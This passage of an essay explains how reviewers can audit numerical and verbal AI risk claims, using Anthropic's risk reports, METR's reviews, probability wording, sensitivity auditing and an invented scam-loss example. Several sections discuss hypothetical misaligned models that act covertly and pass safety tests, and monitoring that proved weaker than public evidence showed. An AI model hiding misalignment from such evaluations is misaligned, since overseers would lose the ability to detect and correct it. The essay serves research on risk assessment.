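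The overall verdict on misalignment rose from "very low but not negligible" to "low", although Anthropic thought the evidence might still support "very low". Readers can't tell from these labels whether the company thought the risk had grown by half or a hundredfold. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* also shortened the earlier verdict to "very low", which was a separate verdict in the February table.

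### METR agreed for different reasons

METR, the nonprofit that measures AI time horizons, reviewed the August verdict. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low. This was their best guess, and they based it mainly on their view that the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and to its training of the models to behave well.

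The reason a model is judged safe affects how long that judgment will hold. If a model is safe because its training gave it good goals, a more capable model trained the same way might be safe too. If it is safe because it isn't capable enough to be dangerous, every improvement weakens the argument, and AI companies improve their models every few months.

Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's method would have detected a higher risk. Much of the company's argument relies on having looked for severe misalignment and found none. This is good evidence only if the search would probably have found any that existed. Anthropic's first claim, that its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, therefore supports most of the others.

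Suppose, as an invented example, that before any tests there is a 5% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and that a safe model passes the tests 95% of the time. If a dangerous model would pass only 10% of the time, then a pass lowers the chance that this model is dangerous to about 0.6%. If a dangerous model would pass 80% of the time, a pass lowers it only to 4.2%. The two answers differ by a factor of almost eight because of the dangerous model's pass rate, which nobody can measure directly. METR (2026) had already disputed how sensitive these tests were when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March.

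In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in a heading that METR "affirms risk is low", though he also mentioned its questions about the method. "Affirms" is a strong word for METR's agreement, which was a best guess by reviewers who doubted that the method would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

METR had similar doubts about another part of the reports, which covers AI that automates research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* judged that the February edition did not adequately support its verdict of "very low" risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

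### What the reviewers could see

| Review | What the reviewers saw | What the company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Barrett and colleagues, April | Published documents | Comment on a draft |
| METR on misalignment, October | Anthropic's internal report and nothing else | Veto the review or redact any part |
| METR on automated research, November | The internal report and extensive private data | Redact non-public information |

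Anthropic did not redact anything from the October review, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions after the company read it. They described the review as "relatively lightweight". The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

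In November, METR had much better access but could share less of what it saw. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

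These redactions also limit what readers can check about the pace of AI progress. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and the AI Futures Project used that estimate in its latest forecast. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret it. Outsiders who can't see the evidence have to accept METR's judgment in place of the company's.

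Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, considers this a central problem. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. She would prefer outside investigators to publish as much evidence as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. If reviewers publish only a verdict, she argues, nobody can tell a careful reviewer from a friendly one. She accepts that some redactions are unavoidable.

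### How people interpret words for probability

Research on other subjects suggests readers will interpret "very low" in widely different ways. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the CIA analyst Sherman Kent described a 1951 report that called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When he asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

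Organizations have responded by defining the words, but their definitions disagree:

| Phrase | US intelligence agencies | UN climate panel (IPCC) |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |

Readers also tend to ignore a definition printed somewhere else. In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Bonnie Wintle and colleagues tested the intelligence scale on 924 people. Without a guide to the numbers, people's interpretations matched the official meaning 32% of the time on average. When the range appeared in brackets beside each phrase, this rose to 66%. Offering the guide in a separate window or a pop-up did not help much.

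Words convey the chance of rare events especially badly. In 2004, Peter Knapp, Theo Raynor and Dianne Berry told some heart patients that pancreatitis was a "rare" side effect of their medicine, which meant a chance of 0.04%. On average, these patients estimated the chance at 18%, 450 times the true figure. Patients who saw the percentage instead gave an average estimate of 2.1%. Seeing the percentage removed most of the error, but their estimate was still about 50 times the true figure.

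On these scales, the verdict of Anthropic's August report is surprisingly uncertain. The company considered it "very unlikely" that its models had severe, pervasive misalignment that it didn't know about, and "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm from it. If we read "somewhat likely" as "likely", the intelligence scale gives a 5% to 20% chance of the misalignment and a 20% to 45% chance that the safeguards fail. Multiplying these gives a 1% to 9% chance of both. The climate panel's scale gives 0% to about 3%. The risk of catastrophe would be lower, because a misaligned model might never attempt anything catastrophic. Anthropic follows neither scale and probably had much smaller probabilities in mind, but we can't tell from its wording how small they were.

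Even a shared scale of this kind wouldn't be enough. The lowest category on the intelligence scale covers 1% to 5%, and the lowest category on the climate panel's scale covers everything below 1%. Neither scale would distinguish the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from Thorstad's 0.00002% chance of catastrophe, although the first is 19,000 times as high.

The argument for using words instead of numbers is that a figure would suggest knowledge nobody has, as Anthropic's uplift threshold of 2.8 did. People also quote numbers without their caveats.

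That is a good argument against publishing a single figure such as 0.3%, but a weaker one against publishing a range. A company that can only narrow the risk to within a factor of 100 could write "very low (between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year)". The range would still be a judgment, and the company might have to widen it after a review. But METR could say whether it agreed with the range as well as the word, and readers could see how much the risk had grown when the verdict changed from "very low" to "low".

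## What the cases share, and how a reviewer can find the judgments

Each argument in this table depends heavily on one judgment or on a few related ones.

| Case | Decisive judgment | Where it appeared | Evidence for it | Effect on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor risk (WASH-1400) | How often control rods fail together | In the study's calculations | Two guessed bounds | An ordinary average of the bounds gives a failure chance 500 times as high |
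| Carlsmith's six probabilities | The probability of each premise | In the main text, labelled as subjective | Arguments without records | The risk ranges from about 1% to about 40% |
| *AI 2027* timeline | Each doubling takes 10% less time | In the write-up, without a range | Intuition | Moves Lifland's date by three years |
| Claude Opus 4 uplift threshold | The tolerable risk and the risk without AI | Not published | Unknown | An 11% higher baseline puts the model at the lower threshold |
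| AI-assisted epidemics | How far AI raises attempts and helps people other than graduates | In a table, partly explained in a footnote | Reasons for the direction but not the size | About two thirds of the rise in yearly risk |
| Compute thresholds in law | 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations | In the legal text | A rough match to the best models of the time | Decides which companies the law covers |
| AI-assisted cybercrime | How many more groups would attack, and how often | In published estimates | Nine experts for one scenario, a language model for the rest | The estimated increase in harm can differ more than tenfold |
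| Company safety arguments | How much harm is "severe" and how low is "very low" | Nowhere | None given | Readers can't tell how much risk the company accepted |

The uplift threshold and the company safety arguments left out the decisive judgment, and more disclosure would have helped in those two cases. In the other six, a careful reader could find the judgment, usually some distance from the headline figure, but had to notice that the published number mattered.

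### Values, form and tolerable risk

The decisive judgments in Carlsmith's argument, the epidemic model and the cybercrime model were mostly numerical values. Evidence can improve such values, as the trial with 153 novices did for part of one of Righetti's guesses.

In WASH-1400 and *AI 2027*, the form of the model mattered more than the input values. The 10% in *AI 2027* makes the curve reach infinity on a fixed date, even though it looks like an ordinary input. More precise data on the other inputs would not have corrected this.

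The uplift threshold, the compute laws and the companies' verdicts all required someone to decide how much risk is tolerable, or how much harm is worth regulating. This is a value judgment with no true answer to estimate, so asking more experts would only reveal what experts prefer. A reviewer can still ask who made the decision and whether the people exposed to the risk had any say in it.

Anthropic's 2.8 probably combined such a choice with an estimated baseline, which outsiders could dispute with evidence only if the company published it separately.

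### Six steps for a reviewer

1. List every number in the argument and every structural assumption, including those that appear only in code, footnotes or cited sources.
2. Label each one as measured, calculated, elicited from experts or assumed.
3. Open the cited source and check that it supports that quantity, for the people and conditions in the argument.
4. Calculate the break-even value of each number.
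5. Replace the form of the model with another that a reasonable person could defend, and recalculate.
6. Ask people who haven't seen the author's numbers to estimate the ones that matter most.

The reviewer has to plan for the last step before reading the argument, because anyone who has read it has already seen the numbers. The list is narrower than Assurance 2.0, the method Barrett and colleagues used on DeepMind's safety case. Assurance 2.0 also tests whether the claims follow from one another.

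Suppose a company publishes this safety claim, in which everything is invented:

> About 2,000 gangs run telephone scams, and each takes $400,000 a year. In our trial, our voice model made scam calls 25% more successful. Our filters block 80% of misuse. The model will therefore add about $40 million a year to losses, well below our limit of $100 million.

The arithmetic is correct, since 2,000 × $400,000 × 0.25 × 0.2 is $40 million. The first four steps give:

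| Number | Label | What the source covers | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 gangs | Elicited | Estimates by two police officers | 5,000 |
| $400,000 per gang | Calculated | Losses that victims reported | $1 million |
| 25% more success | Measured | Students calling volunteers | 62.5% |
| 80% blocked | Measured | Single attempts at 500 forbidden requests | 50% |
| $100 million limit | Assumed | Nothing, because the company chose it | $40 million |

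The claim also contains the structural assumptions that AI makes calls more convincing but not more numerous, that no new gangs form, and that a gang gives up after one refusal.

Because the model multiplies its inputs together, a 2.5-fold error in any one of them is enough to reach the limit. For the filters, that would mean 50% of misuse gets through instead of 20%. A reviewer therefore can't rank the inputs by their break-even values alone, and has to ask which of them could plausibly be wrong by that much.

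The filter figure is the obvious one to doubt, because the test counted single attempts and a gang can try again. If every attempt had an independent 20% chance of getting through, 67% of the gangs that tried five times would succeed, and the added losses would be $134 million. Real attempts aren't independent, since a filter that blocks a request once will probably block a similar one. The true share after five attempts is therefore probably between 20% and 67%, a range that includes the break-even value of 50%.

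Next, the reviewer changes the form of the calculation. If automated calling also lets each gang make 50% more calls, takings rise by a factor of 1.25 × 1.5, or 1.875. The uplift is then 87.5% instead of 25%, and the model adds $140 million even if the filters work as claimed.

Finally, the reviewer asks three fraud investigators what share of gangs would get past the filters within a month. They answer 30%, 60% and 90%. If they had first read that the filters block 80% of misuse, they might all have answered close to 20%.

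The reviewer still can't conclude that losses will exceed $100 million. But the company shouldn't describe its estimate as "well below" the limit until it has tested how often persistent users get through.

### Grading a number with NUSAP

Both the 80% and the 25% are labelled "measured", so the label doesn't show which number is better. The NUSAP notation (numeral, unit, spread, assessment, pedigree) gives more detail. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, 2012) describes four criteria that reviewers might use to score the pedigree, each on a five-point scale. The next table applies them to two numbers from the scam example, with invented scores from 0 (worst) to 4 (best).

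| | Filters block 80% | 2,000 gangs |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Percent of single test requests | Gangs active in a year |
| Spread | 76 to 84 | 1,000 to 4,000 |
| Assessment | Optimistic | Rough |
| Pedigree: how close the source's quantity is to the one needed | 1 | 3 |
| Pedigree: amount of direct data | 4 | 1 |
| Pedigree: rigor of the method | 3 | 1 |
| Pedigree: comparison with independent measurements | 0 | 0 |

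Someone who looked only at the spread would trust the 80% far more than the 2,000. The first pedigree score shows that the 80% is a precise answer to a different question. According to guidance from PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, statistics cover only the inexactness of a number, while NUSAP also covers ignorance and the unreliability of the method.

The scores are judgments too, and two reviewers could easily disagree by a point. In *Sensitivity auditing*, Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2023) consider the scores less important than the discussion needed to agree on them. More practically, reviewers can use the scores to decide where to spend time. Saltelli and colleagues recommend concentrating on assumptions with both a weak pedigree and a strong influence on the result.

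For example, a Dutch government institute estimated that overhead power lines cause about 0.4 to 0.5 of the country's 110 yearly cases of childhood leukemia. Other researchers later found 35 assumptions behind that estimate, some of which the institute had not stated. A workshop that included the institute's own experts then ranked the assumptions. Those the participants expected to matter most had the weakest support, starting with the assumption that power lines cause leukemia at all.

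The participants ranked influence by judgment rather than calculation, so they may have mistaken doubtful assumptions for influential ones. Still, they found the most troublesome assumptions inside the risk factors that the institute had taken from epidemiologists, where a review of the institute's model alone would have missed them. This is why the reviewer's third step includes opening the source.

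### Sensitivity auditing

Andrea Saltelli and colleagues developed *sensitivity auditing* for models that governments use. Besides doing a sensitivity analysis, the auditor asks why the modelers built the model as they did and who benefits. We shortened the rules in this table from Lo Piano and colleagues' version and chose the warning signs ourselves.

| Rule | Warning sign in an argument about AI risk |
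|---|---|
| Check for rhetorical use of mathematics | More digits or equations than the evidence supports |
| Hunt for assumptions | A choice that appears only in the code |
| Detect "garbage in, garbage out" | Narrow input ranges that make the answer look precise |
| Find sensitive assumptions before they find you | A critic runs the first serious test |
| Aim for transparency | A threshold that no outsider can derive |
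| Do the right sums | A calculation that leaves out people who bear the risk |
| Analyze uncertainty thoroughly | Tests that change one input at a time |

Here, "garbage in, garbage out" applies only to authors who understate the uncertainty in their inputs because honest ranges would make the output useless. Lo Piano and colleagues find something similar in PISA, the international school test. Its organizers published a standard error for each country's score, but in some past rounds certain countries excluded more than the test's limit of 5% of pupils. The standard error doesn't account for these exclusions.

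Authors can also overstate uncertainty. Saltelli and colleagues give the example of the tobacco companies, which exaggerated doubts about the harm from smoking. A reviewer should therefore be as suspicious when an AI company calls a risk too uncertain to act on as when one reports a risk to three significant figures.

A good example of a wrong model form is the safety model for Yucca Mountain in Nevada, a proposed site for storing nuclear waste. The model had 286 sub-models. One important input was how fast water seeps down through the rock, which the analysts assumed was between 0.02 and 1 millimeter a year. Then researchers found a chlorine isotope from atmospheric bomb tests at the depth of the planned storage. To get there so soon after the tests, it must have been carried by water moving about three meters a year, 3,000 times the top of the range. The model had treated the rock as uniform,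 but the water was probably running through cracks. Monte Carlo sampling could not have revealed this error, however many values it drew from the assumed range.

Most of the evidence that sensitivity auditing works comes from examples like these, and the people who developed the method chose many of them. Nobody seems to have tested whether reviewers who follow the seven rules find more errors than equally skilled reviewers who don't.

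### Twenty-nine teams and one dataset

There is better evidence that an author's choices matter even when everyone has the same data. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams of researchers the same records, covering 146,028 pairs of soccer players and referees, and asked whether referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones.

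The teams reported their answers as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. The median was 1.31, which means that the odds of a red card are 31% higher for dark-skinned players, but the estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect, nine did not, and none found a significant effect in the opposite direction.

The teams used different statistical methods and took into account 21 different combinations of other facts about players and referees. The analysts' expertise, their prior beliefs and the marks they gave one another's methods did not explain the spread in their answers. The teams had also received comments from one another and had a chance to revise their work, which should have brought the answers closer together.

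The full range of estimates exaggerates the disagreement. Of the 29 estimates, 24 lie between 1.02 and 1.48, and the highest has a 95% interval from 0.11 to 78.66, which makes it almost uninformative. The question was also ambiguous, because a team could compare all dark-skinned players with all light-skinned ones, or only players who were alike in other ways, such as their position on the field. With the question limited to one clear meaning, 486 reasonable versions of the analysis give a median of 1.28 and a standard deviation of 0.06, compared with 0.45 for the original teams.

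For AI risk, this is an argument for defining the quantity precisely before anyone estimates it, since some of the disagreement over Carlsmith's third premise may have come from readers who understood it differently. It is also an argument for giving the same inputs to a second team, because an author who tests alternative models will test only the ones that come to mind. The soccer teams had records of real red cards, while two teams modelling an AI catastrophe would have far less data to constrain their answers.

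### Belief and plausibility

Experts who answer the same question may also mean different things by their numbers. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2026) recommends asking separately about the evidence for a catastrophe and the evidence against it.

He illustrates the idea with a die that has three visible sides. One has a star, two are blank, and nobody knows what is on the other three. Someone who counts only the visible sides would put the chance of rolling a star at 1/3. But only one of the six sides definitely has a star, so the *belief* in a star is 1/6. Two sides definitely don't, so its *plausibility* is 4/6. The gap between belief and plausibility is ignorance, and it shrinks as we learn what is on the other sides.

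For AI, Lohn suggests that experts divide 100% among three answers: certain that a catastrophe will happen, certain that it won't, and ignorant. He then calculates a probability by dividing the first share by the sum of the first two. In one study, a group worried about AI put the risk at 25% and a skeptical group put it at 0.1%. These two sets of answers would produce those probabilities:

| | Catastrophe | No catastrophe | Ignorance | Probability |
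|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% |
| Skeptical group | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% |

Both groups would then have the same belief in catastrophe but disagree about the evidence against it. Nobody asked the groups for such figures, so this shows only that they could hold the same belief despite a 250-fold gap in probability. Lohn thinks the groups' stated reasons point to a real difference in belief.

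The method adds a structural assumption, because someone has to choose how to combine the experts' answers. Lohn gives the example of two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the rest of each answer is ignorance, their combined belief is 32%. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, a standard rule gives 4.2% and another gives 3%. He acknowledges that the rules can produce strange results and that experts may be no better at judging belief than at judging probability. He aims more for clearer communication than for accuracy.

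The two questions seem more useful to a reviewer than the arithmetic. In the scam example, no test establishes or rules out losses above $100 million, so belief is close to zero and plausibility is close to one. A single probability, such as 40%, would hide how little anyone had tested.

### Tracking and testing assumptions

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts and describes the state of the field in mid-2026. Its authors include developers of both SaferAI's method and the main alternative they compare it with, so they have an interest in the field's success, but they are frank about its gaps.

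Modelers make many assumptions while building a model and have no standard way to track them. Jackson and colleagues propose a record that links each parameter to its assumptions, the evidence for them and a level of confidence. When a company releases a stronger AI or investigators document a new kind of attack, the people maintaining the model could use the record to see which assumptions to recheck. Workshop participants generally preferred updates after such events to updates on a fixed schedule. By keeping the record current, modelers would do the first two steps of the reviewer's procedure themselves.

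Most current models also treat their parameters as independent, which is rarely justified, according to the paper. For example, an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at avoiding detection. But a model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that might be related, and estimating all those relationships could add more uncertainty than it removes, which is a good reason to keep models small.

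Validation is in a worse state. An insurer can check a flood model against records of floods, but the catastrophes in AI risk models haven't happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them. The workshop did not settle what standard of proof would be enough. It suggested testing parts of a model with randomized trials, and checking whether the ranking of the most important inputs stays the same when different experts supply the numbers. A stable ranking suggests that the model is consistent, but the model could still be wrong.

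The paper also recommends building several models with different forms. Two models might give different figures for the yearly damage and still rank the same safeguard first, and a decision may require only that ranking. However, models whose authors share the same sources and assumptions could give similar results for that reason alone. The same worry applies to using language models as cheap independent estimators in the sixth step, because their training data may have included the author's numbers. Jackson and colleagues also point out that assessing the risk from AI with estimates from the same kind of system is circular.

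### What the procedure costs

Authors who publish numbers make themselves easier to attack, as Anthropic did with its 2.8. Saltelli and colleagues report that when researchers listed the 30 steps and assumptions behind an estimate of the cost of a nuclear accident, the people they consulted largely rejected the model as a guide to policy. Saltelli and colleagues also quote the economist Edward Leamer, who thought one reason analysts rarely use thorough sensitivity tests is that "their honesty seems destructive".

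A reviewer may be right to reject a model. But if reviewers examine only explicit arguments this way, authors will learn to write vaguely. Reviewers can reduce that incentive by applying the same steps to estimates given in words. They should list "very low" with the numbers, as an assumed value that the author did not state, and count the missing number against the argument.

Expert time is a harder limit. Six people spending a day a week for three months on DeepMind's safety case adds up to nearly 80 working days for one argument about one model. Few organizations could do that for every release. Break-even values help reviewers decide what to check first, because an input that would have to be wrong by a factor of 50 to change the conclusion can usually wait. Barrett and colleagues saved time in a similar way, by brainstorming many possible arguments against the safety case and developing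 only the three most promising.

Some inputs are too dangerous to publish, such as the steps at which an attacker most needs help. Jackson and colleagues report support for disclosure in tiers, with general findings for the public and details for trusted technical bodies. Several participants thought that the structure of a model is often more useful to share than its exact values, which tend to be more sensitive. An outsider can't calculate a break-even value from structure alone, but the company can publish that value as a ratio. An attacker would learn almost nothing from a statement such as "Our conclusion changes if the baseline risk is 11% higher than we assumed."

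Authors may also adjust whatever the reviewer doesn't check. Saltelli and colleagues quote a 1981 warning by the modelers Hornberger and Spear that a complex model "can be made to produce virtually any desired behaviour", often with plausible parameters. If reviewers always check a model's parameter values and never its form, a company that wants a particular answer can change the form to get it. A public checklist makes this easier. One defense is for authors to record their assumptions and limits before they see the result, and for reviewers to choose some of their tests afterwards.

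Opponents of regulation can also demand reviews to delay it. In 2006 the US government proposed stricter standards for official risk assessments, and critics said the aim was to bog regulators down "in the name of transparency". An AI company could insist on settling every parameter before it accepts a safeguard. Anthropic did the opposite with Claude Opus 4, adding protections while still unsure whether the model needed them. A deadline for the review, with the safeguards in place until then, would remove most of the benefit of stalling.
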